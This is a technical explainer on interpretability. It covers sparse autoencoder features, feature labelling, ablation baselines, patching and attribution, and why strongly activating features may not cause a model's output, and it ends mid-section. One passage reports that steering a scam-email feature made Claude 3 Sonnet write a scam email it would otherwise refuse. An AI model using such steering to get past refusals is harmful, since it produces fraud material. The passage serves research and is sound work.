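# Why the Features That Activate Most Are Not Necessarily the Ones That Cause a Model's Output

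## Features, activations and what "top-activating" means

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's outputs through its internal computation. For large language models, these explanations are now usually given in terms of features. A feature is a learned unit that takes an activation value, often zero, on each piece of text, and researchers give it a label such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers often explain a model's behaviour by listing the features that activated most strongly during it, but the features on such a list did not necessarily cause the behaviour.

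### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, parts of words, single characters or even parts of characters. It represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, divides each layer into two parts. Self-attention compares the vector at one position with those at other positions and draws in information from the ones that match. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then performs a non-linear computation on the result. Each part adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The logits determine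 the probability that each token comes next.

The individual numbers inside a model rarely have a clear meaning on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small one-layer model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's working hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, or combination of many neurons. If this is right, finding the properties a model represents means looking for directions.

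### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes the activation vector x at one place in the model and rewrites it as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the SAE's two steps as follows:

Encode: a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

Decode: x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

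Each entry of the vector a is one feature's activation, and a usually has many more entries than x. The function σ sets negative values to zero (in some designs, everything below a learned threshold), so most entries are exactly zero. A feature's row in the encoder determines when it activates. Its column in W_dec, called its decoder direction, is the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when it is active.

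Training balances reconstruction error against sparsity. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the loss is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance between x and x̂. The second, the sparsity penalty, is a constant λ times the sum of all the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of its decoder direction. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes a common alternative, TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest activations on each token.

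In a small made-up example, x = (3, 4, 2) and four features have decoder directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0), d₃ = (0, 0, 1) and d₄ = (0.6, 0.8, 0). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same four vectors as its rows, with biases of −4, −4, −1 and −1, and the decoder bias is zero. Multiplying x by each row gives 3, 4, 2 and 5. Adding the biases gives −1, 0, 1 and 4, and σ turns the −1 into 0, so a = (0, 0, 1, 4) and two features are active. The decoder adds one unit of d₃ to four units of d₄ and gets x̂ = (2.4, 3.2, 1).

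The reconstruction error is x − x̂ = (0.6, 0.8, 1). Its squared length is 2, about 7% of the squared length of x. The same two features could have reproduced x perfectly with activations of 2 and 5, but the sparsity penalty favors smaller activations. With λ = 2, the perfect reconstruction has a loss of 0 + 2 × 7 = 14, compared with 2 + 2 × 5 = 12 for the imperfect one. Features 1 and 2 have zero activation even though x is large in their directions, because d₄ covers both directions with less total activation. So which features count as active on a text depends partly on what else is in the dictionary.

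In real models the error is larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream at the middle layer of Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A list of active features therefore can't account for the remaining variance, which was up to 35%. On 113 text-classification tasks assembled by Kantamneni and colleagues, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues attribute this result to the information lost in reconstruction.

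Neither term of the loss involves the model's output. Bricken and colleagues noted that an SAE could therefore, in theory, learn features that reflect structure in the training text but are irrelevant to what the network does, so they also checked the effects of individual features.

### Three rankings with one name

Researchers use "top-activating" for three procedures that answer different questions.

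To learn what a single feature responds to, researchers rank texts by how strongly they activate it. The highest-ranked texts are its top-activating examples. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, illustrate each feature with passages from the 20 texts that activate it most. These examples show what kind of text activates the feature most strongly, but they reveal little about the texts that activate it weakly.

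To explain what happened on one text, a researcher can rank features by how strongly they activate on it, and the highest-ranked are the top-activating features. Grindrod looked up the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim", using the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Four features were noticeably active. Their human-written labels, with each feature's activation as a share of its own maximum, were forms of "grow" (45%), words ending in "-ing" (12%), words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" (15%, with a question mark in the label), and verbs to do with the human body (8%). The order of such a list depends on the unit, since a feature at 15% of its maximum can add a shorter vector than another at 12%. Grindrod chose this case because it was unusually clean; most tokens have more active features, some of them hard to interpret.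 The list shows which features the SAE found active at that word, but not which of them mattered for the next word.

Researchers usually look for the features "behind" a behaviour through contrastive selection, which means comparing texts with the behaviour to texts without it and ranking features by how much their activations differ. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) lists correlations, differences between class means, and separate tests for each feature as the usual statistics. The resulting ranking can be very different from a ranking by activation alone. A feature that averages 9 in both sets is the top-activating feature for almost any single text, but it drops out of the contrastive ranking because its average doesn't differ between the sets, while a feature that averages 2 in one set and 0 in the other moves to the top.

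Contrastive selection establishes an association, which is enough for some purposes. For example, Peng and colleagues describe work that uses SAE features to find which concepts predict clicks on news headlines, where the aim is to learn about headlines. The association is weaker evidence for explaining a model, because the two sets being compared may also differ in length, layout or number of digits, and a feature that tracks one of those differences will rank high too.

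### How features get their labels

An SAE outputs numerical values without describing what they represent. Peng and colleagues distinguish a feature, which is a numerical value, from a concept, which is a description in ordinary language. A label is then a hypothesis that a particular feature corresponds to a particular concept.

People can label features by reading their top-activating examples, but they can't do this for millions of features. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used a language model to write the labels. They ran 10 million tokens of text through the model under study, picked 40 passages of 32 tokens on which a given feature was active, marked the active tokens with their strengths, and asked Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for a short description. To score the description, they gave it to a language model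 with new passages and asked which ones activate the feature. Random descriptions score about 0.5 on this test.

The choice of the 40 passages had a large effect on the labels. For one feature, the top-activating examples led to a label about buffers, things that separate or shield one thing from another. Examples from the whole activation range showed that the feature also responded to "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the wider label raised the score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another feature, the top examples led to a sensible label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. On average, though, the labels from top examples did worse, and their accuracy fell most on weak activations. A later protocol, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),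 combines up to ten top-activating examples with five from each quarter of the range. It also tests labels on passages where the feature is inactive but one with a similar decoder direction is active, which is a harder test than random text.

A feature's strongest activations can be unrepresentative of the rest, even when the feature has a clear interpretation. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic-script feature is active. That share rises to 98% where the activation exceeds 5 and falls to 25% where the feature is barely active. Similarly, the strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet are essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*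 objects to the feature's name because the text is usually not about the bridge when the feature is active.

Bricken and colleagues answer this sort of worry by arguing that strong activations deserve the most attention because they have the largest effects. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. For deeper models they offer only heuristic arguments, which they admit are not conclusive. The argument is reasonable when comparing a single feature at different strengths, but it gives no reason to think that the strongest of several different features has the largest effect.

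A high score does not guarantee that a label is correct either. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests features on new passages generated to fit their labels. Eight features had label scores above 0.9 but a sensitivity of zero, meaning that none of the new passages activated them. For three of these features, the passages may be the problem, because they opened with the words meant to activate the feature. The labels for the other five seem to fit the examples already collected without capturing what the features respond to.

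### The logit lens

All of this concerns the encoder's end of a feature. The logit lens is a quick way to look at the other end. The technique takes a vector from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step to it, as if no layers remained. Applied to the decoder direction d_i of a feature, it computes

ℓ(f_i) = W_unembedᵀ LN(d_i)

where LN is the model's final normalisation and W_unembed the matrix that produces the logits. The output is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the feature would promote if its direction went straight to the output. Arad and colleagues keep the top 20. For one feature in layer 22 of a Gemma 2 model, the first five are all spellings of "hair".

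In the example worked by hand, suppose a token has the unembedding vector (1, 1, 0). Leaving out the normalisation, its dot product with d₄ is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4, so at an activation of 4 the feature would add 5.6 to the token's logit. That figure holds only if no layers follow the feature. Later layers also read the residual stream, so the real effect may be larger, smaller or of the opposite sign. The lens is also known to give unreadable results in early layers, though Arad and colleagues found coherent token lists for many features as early as layers 0 and 1.

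Even in a one-layer model, logit lens scores can overstate a feature's role. Bricken and colleagues list three ways this can happen: the weights may be too small to matter once multiplied by real activations, the feature may activate only where other features make the promoted tokens extremely unlikely, or the approximation of the normalisation may be poor. They ruled these out for the Arabic feature by setting its activation to zero, which made the model's predictions of Arabic tokens worse. The logit lens needs no example texts and almost no compute, but it gives a hypothesis about a feature's effect that still needs such a check.

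### From "fires strongly here" to "is responsible for this"

When Anthropic announced its results on Claude 3 Sonnet, it described a feature that activates when the model reads a scam email, and said that this "presumably" supports the model's ability to recognise such emails and warn the user. Anthropic had observed when the feature is active, and was inferring what the rest of the model does with it. It also reported that artificially activating the feature strongly enough made the model write a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do. This is evidence that the feature can change the output, but not that it helps the model recognise scams or warn the user, which is the role its activations had suggested.

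To conclude from a feature's strong activation that it caused an output, we have to assume both that its label is right and that the feature affects that output. The label is right if the feature responds to scam emails and not, say, to urgent requests in general. Templeton and colleagues treat these as separate claims and try to establish each for the features they describe. An accurate label doesn't establish the causal claim, since features with clear activation descriptions may have weak or unexpected causal effects, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*.

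In an example from Guo and colleagues, the model Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A statistical method that ranks features from activations and outputs alone selected 39 features for this kind of task. Setting the top-ranked feature's activation to zero barely changed the probability. Doing the same to the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Yet this second change altered the model's activations only a quarter as much as the first. Guo and colleagues picked the example after their main analysis, and it does not show how common such reversals are.

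## What it means for a feature to cause an output

When Guo and colleagues set one feature to zero, the probability of "Turkish" rose. This result is causal because they compared two runs of the same model on the same text that differed only in that edit. Every causal claim about a feature is a comparison between the model's original output and its output after a specified change to the feature.

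Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, trace the idea of causal dependence to the philosopher David Lewis. On his account, an event E depends causally on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Usually nobody can observe what would have happened without C, but researchers can rerun a neural network on the same input with one internal value changed. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a very small example, using a network that answers "true" when its output is above zero. On one input, a hidden value is −0.34 and the output is −1.2. Setting the hidden value to 1.34 raises the output to 0.48, which changes the answer to "true".

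Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of a part S of the model on a text x as

s(S, x) = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with S set to a baseline value))

where f is the model and M is a measure that turns its output into a number. A positive effect means that S was supporting the output, and a negative one that S was holding it back. For "Turkish", the effect is 0.349 − 0.403 = −0.054. The effect on a behaviour is the average of s over many prompts that show it.

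### What the claim has to specify

The claim "this feature caused the answer" can be true or false only once someone specifies the edit to the feature, the baseline value, the token positions, the prompts and the output measure.

A claim about a feature's effect needs to state how the feature was removed, because different edits can give different results. In the worked example of the previous section, x was (3, 4, 2), and feature 4 had an activation of 4 and the decoder direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). If no layers follow, a token with the unembedding vector (1, 1, 0) has a logit of 7. Subtracting the feature's contribution from x leaves (0.6, 0.8, 2) and lowers the logit by 5.6. Replacing x with the SAE's reconstruction, minus feature 4, leaves (0, 0, 1) and lowers the logit by 7. The extra 1.4 comes from discarding the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, not from removing the feature.

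Position matters because models move information between tokens. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". In this model, erasing "Nobel" at its own position prevents the answer if done before the head copies the word, but has no effect afterwards.

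The choice of prompts limits what a patching experiment can find. Swapping activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" picks out the parts of the model that process which leader is named. It will miss any part that makes the answer a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds only for the kind of prompts used.

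They also show how much the choice of output measure can matter. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. They mostly trust the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. But an edit that damages the model may lower the wrong answer's logit and so look helpful. Counting right answers misses any effect too small to change the top answer.

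### Two baselines, two answers

The choice of baseline alone can change whether a feature counts as a cause of the output. Suppose a feature is active on almost every text, with an average activation of 9. On one prompt its activation is 10, and the model's logit for "Rome" is 3 higher than its logit for "Paris". Each unit of the feature's activation adds 0.5 to that difference. Setting the feature to zero lowers the difference by 5, to −2, so the model answers "Paris". Setting it to its average lowers the difference by only 0.5, to 2.5, so the model still answers "Rome".

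Both results are correct. The zero baseline measures how much the output depends on the feature being active at all, and the average baseline measures how much it depends on the feature being one unit higher than usual. The average is the better comparison for explaining why the model said "Rome" on this particular prompt, because the feature does almost the same thing on every other text. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, the average over ordinary text is so close to zero that the two baselines nearly agree. They therefore disagree most for features that are active nearly everywhere, which also tend to top lists ranked by activation. The average also has to come from a stated set of texts, because an average taken only from texts that show the behaviour may leave even a rare feature switched on.

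Interpretability researchers don't agree on a baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value for the model and repeats its main zero-ablation experiments using averages instead. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that an unusual zero can itself send a strong signal to later layers, while the average is the best general guess at a value those layers have no access to.

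Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, measured how large this problem can be. They distinguish two ways an ablation does damage. Deletion removes information the model was using, while spoofing inserts misleading information or a value that conflicts with everything else the model has computed. To reduce spoofing, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right next word is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the component's average value. None of these constants carries any information about the sentence, so the extra damage must come from spoofing, which therefore accounts for most of the damage from zero ablation on this task.

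The baseline also affected which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each baseline's ranking of components with the ranking they got by inserting activations from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.825 for the average baseline and 0.590 for the zero baseline.

These components were attention heads and MLP blocks. An SAE feature is inactive on most tokens, so zero is a much more ordinary value for it, and spoofing is probably less severe. In the image networks of *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), setting units to zero even did significantly less damage than setting them to their average.

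### Ablation, steering, patching and attribution

A researcher can ablate, steer or patch a feature by adding c times its decoder direction d to the residual stream. The three methods differ in how the researcher chooses c.

To ablate a feature, a researcher runs the model on a text, records the output, and runs it again with an edit at the SAE's layer. If the baseline is zero, she reads the feature's activation a and adds −a times d to the layer's activation vector. If the baseline is the average activation ā, she adds (ā − a) times d instead. The later layers compute as usual from the altered vector, and she compares the two outputs. Ablation tests whether the output depended on the feature's activation on this text. If the feature was already at its baseline value, the edit changes nothing.

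Steering adds the feature's direction multiplied by a number α that the researcher picks freely, often at every token, whether or not the feature was active. This tests whether a push in that direction can change the output. For example, when Anthropic steered with a scam-email feature, the model wrote a scam email. Such a result shows a possible effect, but the push may be far larger than any activation in normal use, and the feature may have been inactive in the cases that need explaining.

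Patching takes the new value from a second text. In the standard procedure of Heimersheim and Nanda, the researcher runs "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs "The Colosseum is in", replaces the chosen activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". For a single feature, c is its activation in the Louvre run minus its activation in the Colosseum run. The two prompts have the same language and grammar, so any change in the output comes from the information the feature carries about the landmark. Patching is therefore a narrower test than ablation, which removes all the information the feature carries.

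Attribution estimates the effect of editing a feature without running the model a second time. The researcher computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output measure changes with the feature's activation, and multiplies it by the size of the planned edit. One gradient calculation covers every feature, so attribution takes far less computation than editing features one by one. The result equals the effect of the intervention if the output keeps changing at its current rate throughout the edit.

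That condition often fails. Suppose a later unit outputs only the part of its input above 3, and our feature feeds it an activation of 4. The gradient is 1, so attribution predicts that setting the feature to zero will lower the unit's output by 4, but the true drop is 1. If the unit instead outputs its input up to a maximum of 3, the gradient is 0 and attribution predicts no change, but the true drop is 3. Integrated gradients gives the correct drop in both cases by averaging the gradient along the path from the baseline to the actual value, though it takes more computation and still needs a baseline. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) relates this method to interventions. Barez and colleagues recommend checking attribution scores against the effects of real interventions, using the correlation or average error between them.

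### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Heimersheim and Nanda use a "clean" prompt on which the behaviour occurs and a "corrupted" one on which it doesn't. If patching a feature's corrupted value into the clean run breaks the behaviour, the feature was necessary to maintain it. If patching its clean value into the corrupted run brings the behaviour back, the feature was sufficient to restore it.

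A feature can pass a test of necessity and fail a test of sufficiency, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives an answer only when features A and B are both active. Corrupting either one breaks the answer, so both are necessary, but restoring one does not bring the answer back while the other is still corrupted. If either feature is enough by itself, restoring one brings the answer back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Both kinds of feature can be called a "cause", so a report of a causal effect should state which test the feature passed.

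Barez and colleagues turn these notions into scores, with each term averaged over prompts:

Necessity = 1 − M(feature ablated) / M(unedited)

Sufficiency = M(everything except the feature ablated) / M(unedited)

Specificity = |s(target behaviour)| / sum of |s| over the target and control behaviours

If a model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and 0.6 after we ablate a feature, the feature's necessity is 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25, so a quarter of the performance depended on it. If the same ablation changes three control behaviours by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, the feature's specificity is the change in the target behaviour divided by the total change across all four behaviours, or 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. Specificity depends heavily on the choice of controls, and a researcher who tests only unrelated behaviours will get a misleadingly high value.

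The sufficiency formula is stricter than the patching test because ablating everything else also freezes the later parts of the model through which a feature in a middle layer would normally act. Patching is more practical for testing a single feature, while the formula suits circuits, which are sets of components that together produce a behaviour. But Barez and colleagues report that even a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

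### Mediation and causal abstraction

Mediation concerns the whole route from the input through the feature to the output. Suppose the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" is −4 on the Louvre prompt and 4 on the Colosseum prompt. Changing the landmark then has a total effect of 8. If we run the Louvre prompt with one feature set to its Colosseum value, and the difference rises to −2, the indirect effect through that feature is 2, so the feature mediates a quarter of the total effect. The remaining 6 is called the direct effect, although it includes every route that bypasses the feature.

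Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. Either a concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group, could mediate the refusal. The refusal looks the same in both cases, but they expect a model that uses the concept to behave far more reliably on new requests.

Causal abstraction applies the same reasoning to a complete explanation. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm, matches each of its variables to a place in the network, and checks whether changing a variable has the same effect on the output as changing the matching place. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) introduces the test with a small network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think the network adds the first two, stores their sum at a certain place, and then adds the third. We run it on 1, 2 and 3, but replace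 the activation at that place with the one it had on 4, 5 and 6. If we are right, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Geiger and colleagues score an explanation by the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

### What makes the feature fire, and what the feature does

A feature mediates between input and output only if the input affects its activation and its activation affects the output. These are separate causal links, so each requires its own evidence.

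It can also be hard to establish which part of an input causes a feature to activate. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained an SAE at each layer of CLIP-ViT-L/14, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. One feature, which they named "Despair", activated most on a patch of bare floor in the background. When they used attribution to trace the activation back through the network, they found that spilled pills elsewhere in the picture had driven it. They report that the feature activates only when spilled pills and a frowning face appear together. Self-attention had brought information about both to the floor patch.

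To test their method more widely, Han and colleagues started from a blank image and inserted patches of the original one at a time, in order of either activation or attribution. They measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered much faster across the layers with the attribution order, which had a modest advantage even for features that peak on the object they represent. AttnLRP, an attribution method designed for attention layers, worked best of the four they tried.

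They also inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand, looking for ones that activate most strongly somewhere other than the part of the image that causes the activation. Such features were rare before layer 9, and the only ones found in those layers were active on a special summary token that belongs to no patch. They were most common at layer 22, at about 14%. They acknowledge that this sorting is subjective, and a mostly blank image is an unusual input that could produce unusual activations. Still, the insertion test measures the effect of changing the input, which a list of top-activating patches doesn't show.

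Language models mix information from context in the same way, although Han and colleagues leave testing on text to future work. A feature that activates most strongly on a full stop could be responding to the sentence before it. Paulo and colleagues' labelling method marks the active tokens in each passage, so the labeller will tend to look for the cause in those tokens.

The vision study shows what activates the "Despair" feature, but not whether the feature changes the image model's output.

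### Right and wrong labels, real and absent effects

Since a label can be right or wrong whether or not the feature affects the output, there are four combinations:

| | Editing the feature changes the output | Editing the feature changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The label is right** | The property in the label drives a feature that affects the output. | The feature registers the property, but the output doesn't depend on it. |
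| **The label is wrong** | The feature is a real cause with a false description. | The feature is neither what its label claims nor a cause of the output. |

A feature that affects the output but has the wrong label is the easiest case to misread. Suppose a feature labelled "reasoning" actually tracks the punctuation and line breaks of step-by-step answers. Ablating it might well make the model run its steps together and get more sums wrong. A researcher who trusts the label will conclude that she has found a feature for reasoning and proved that it matters. Her experiment does prove that the feature matters, but neither it nor a second ablation tests the label. To test the label, she would have to vary the punctuation and the reasoning separately in the input and see which one changes the feature's activation.

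A feature can also have an accurate label but no effect on the output. For example, a feature that responds only to French text may be among the most active features whenever the model reads a sum written in French. If ablating it leaves the answer unchanged, its activation correctly indicates that the text is French but does not explain the answer. This null result applies only to the edit and prompts that the researcher tried, and another feature may have compensated for the ablation.

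A label can also be partly wrong because it is too specific. Geiger and colleagues retell an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson target. Saying that crimson caused the peck is misleading, because the bird would have pecked at scarlet too. A "Golden Gate Bridge" label is misleading in the same way if the feature also responds to other bridges.

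Better examples of when a feature activates can correct its label, but we can't tell from activations alone whether the feature affects the output, or how.

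## Why activation data alone cannot determine a feature's effect

A table of feature activations and model outputs is generally not enough to determine how editing a feature would change the output. Researchers faced a version of this problem before they used SAEs, when they trained probes to learn what information language models represent.

### The lesson from probing

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's activations. An accurate probe suggests that the activations contain information about the property, but the language model may not use that information.

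A probe may score well because it has learned the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained probes to predict them. A probe can do this only by memorising which tag goes with which word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random tags, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence about the language model. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on the random tags, which makes its result more informative.

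In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on from BERT's last layer of activations, and repeated this until new probes did no better than guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

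Probes predicted whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing this information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at 94%. Probes identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, and removing that information lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 62%. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to 90%. Across six properties, a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, but six is a small sample. The phrase result also applies only to the last layer, and BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing phrase-boundary information lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point.

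A model may also encode information that its task doesn't require. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on tasks that need a property, such as verb tense, with models trained on tasks that don't, and reports similar probe accuracy for both.

A feature that ranks high in contrastive selection is like an accurate probe. Its activation predicts the behaviour, but the feature may play no part in producing it. Guo and colleagues formalise this point in a mathematical result about what activation data can and can't establish.

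### Many models fit the same data

The argument is easiest to follow in their two-number example. Suppose a model's activation vector has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a separate feature controls each. On every text we have, the two features are equally active. The activations might be (1, 1), (2, 2) and (4, 4), with outputs of 1, 2 and 4. The activation is then H = (X, X), where X varies from text to text.

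Suppose the rest of the model computes F(x) = x₂. Editing x₁ then has an effect of 0. But if we fit a line that predicts the output from x₁, its slope is 1, so it wrongly predicts that raising x₁ by 1 will raise the output by 1.

If the rest of the model computed F(x) = x₁ instead, the activations and outputs would be exactly the same, but the effect would be 1. The activations and outputs would also be the same if it computed F(x) = x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂) for any number t, because x₁ − x₂ is zero on every text. Raising x₁ by 1 would then change the output by t. So the data are compatible with any value of the effect, and more texts on which x₁ = x₂ would not narrow it down.

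The general argument has three premises:

1. Natural prompts move the activations only along some directions. In the example, they move only along the diagonal, where x₁ and x₂ change together.
2. Two models can give the same output at every activation that natural prompts produce and still respond differently to a move in some other direction.
3. Editing one feature can move the activations in such a direction. Raising x₁ alone leaves the diagonal.

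To state the conclusion precisely, we need a measure of the edit's effect. Guo and colleagues use attribution. If Δ(H) is the edit to the activation H, and ∇F(H) is the gradient of the output measure there, the attribution is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts.

Let V be the set of all directions that we can build by adding and scaling differences between the activations natural prompts produce. Let ū = E[Δ(H)] be the average edit. Finally, let 𝓕 be the class of response functions we are willing to consider for the part of the model after the edit. Proposition 1 assumes that 𝓕 contains the true function F, and that adding any affine function (a linear function plus a constant) to a member of 𝓕 gives another member. It then states:

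If ū is not in V, then for every real number r, some function G in 𝓕 produces the same activation and output data as F and has α(Δ) = r.

The proof adds something to F that is invisible on natural prompts. Take a direction ζ at right angles to everything in V, and one observed activation x₁ (now a whole vector), and define

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

At any observed x, the difference x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and G agrees with F. But the gradient of G is everywhere the gradient of F plus ζ, which changes the attribution by ū · ζ. Since ū has a part outside V, we can choose ζ to make this change any number. The full effect of the edit changes by the same amount, so the problem does not arise from attribution being only an estimate.

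Every score computed from activations and outputs alone has the same value under F and G, so choosing a better statistic can't remove the ambiguity. Such scores include correlations, differences between class means, rank tests and probe coefficients.

### How much the conditions matter

The condition on 𝓕 matters because someone who had grounds to rule out most response functions might still recover the effect from the data. For example, assuming that the output never changes in unobserved directions selects F(x) = (x₁ + x₂)/2 in the two-feature example. This gives an effect of 0.5, which is wrong if the model computes x₂. Assuming that the gradient changes slowly doesn't help either, because the added term changes the gradient by the same amount everywhere. A known limit on the size of the gradient would at least confine the effect to a range.

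The other condition is that the edit leaves V. If activations varied at least a little in every direction, V would be the whole space and the proposition would not apply. Guo and colleagues measured how much of an average steering edit lay outside the span of their observed activations, and the median was over 99.9% in every model. This result was almost inevitable because they compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, which can span at most ten directions, while a token's activation vector in these models has between 768 and 4,096 entries. The proposition therefore applies to their test data, but they state that the figure doesn't measure how many directions natural text covers in general.

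A much larger collection of texts might, in principle, make the effect recoverable. But this would require learning how the output responds to changes in thousands of dimensions, using data in which features often activate together. Most discovery methods don't attempt this and look at one feature at a time.

### Three sources of error

For methods that fit a line, Guo and colleagues also work out exactly how the prediction and the attribution differ. Let ρ(Δ) be the change in output that a linear probe predicts for an edit. Then

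ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

where s is the Stein residual, c is the omitted-variable term and e is the edit-gradient covariance. Each has a simple example.

The Stein residual can arise when the output is a nonlinear function of a feature's activation. Suppose the activation coordinate is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the output is its cube. The outputs are also −1 and 1, so a fitted line has a slope of 1. But the curve has a slope of 3 at both points, so a small change in the activation has three times the effect the line predicts. The residual is therefore s = 1 − 3 = −2. It would be zero if the output were a linear function of the activations, or if the activations followed a Gaussian distribution. SAE activations are far from Gaussian because most of them are zero.

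The omitted-variable term is the error in the two-feature example. The line attributes the effect of x₂ to x₁, so ρ = 1, α = 0 and c = 1. In a language model, the omitted variable can also be the same feature at another token. Many probes use only the activations at the final token of the prompt. If a feature is active on "Turkey" but not at the end of the prompt, the probe predicts that ablating it will do nothing, whatever its real effect.

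The edit-gradient covariance, e, matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the output is x²/4, where x is the activation. The outputs are 0 and 1, so the fitted slope is 0.5. Setting the feature to zero changes its activation by −1 on average, so the probe predicts an effect of −0.5. The gradient, x/2, is 0 on the inactive prompts and 1 on the active ones. Multiplying each edit by its own gradient gives 0 and −2, for an average attribution of −1. The two results differ because the model is most sensitive on the prompts where the edit is largest, and the probe's single slope does not capture this. In this example, e is −0.5 and the other two terms are zero. For steering, e is always zero because the edit is the same on every prompt.

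The last example also shows that the probe can be right when ρ and α differ. Setting the feature to zero changes the output by −1 on the active prompts and by nothing on the others, an average of −0.5. The probe predicts exactly this change, while the attribution is twice the true effect. To find out which is more accurate in a real model, we need to carry out the edits.

### The gap in four language models

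Guo and colleagues did this for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, completing sentences with the right person's name, and simple arithmetic. They used 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to test them, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer as the output.

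The study compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length in tokens. Without this restriction, differences in answer and length would have accounted for 63 to 82% of a probe's coefficient for a typical selected feature, depending on the model.

To select features, they used FDFI, a statistical method that scores each feature's importance for predicting the output while allowing for features that activate together. This produced 756 pairs of a feature and a task with enough data to test. The results were similar across the four models:

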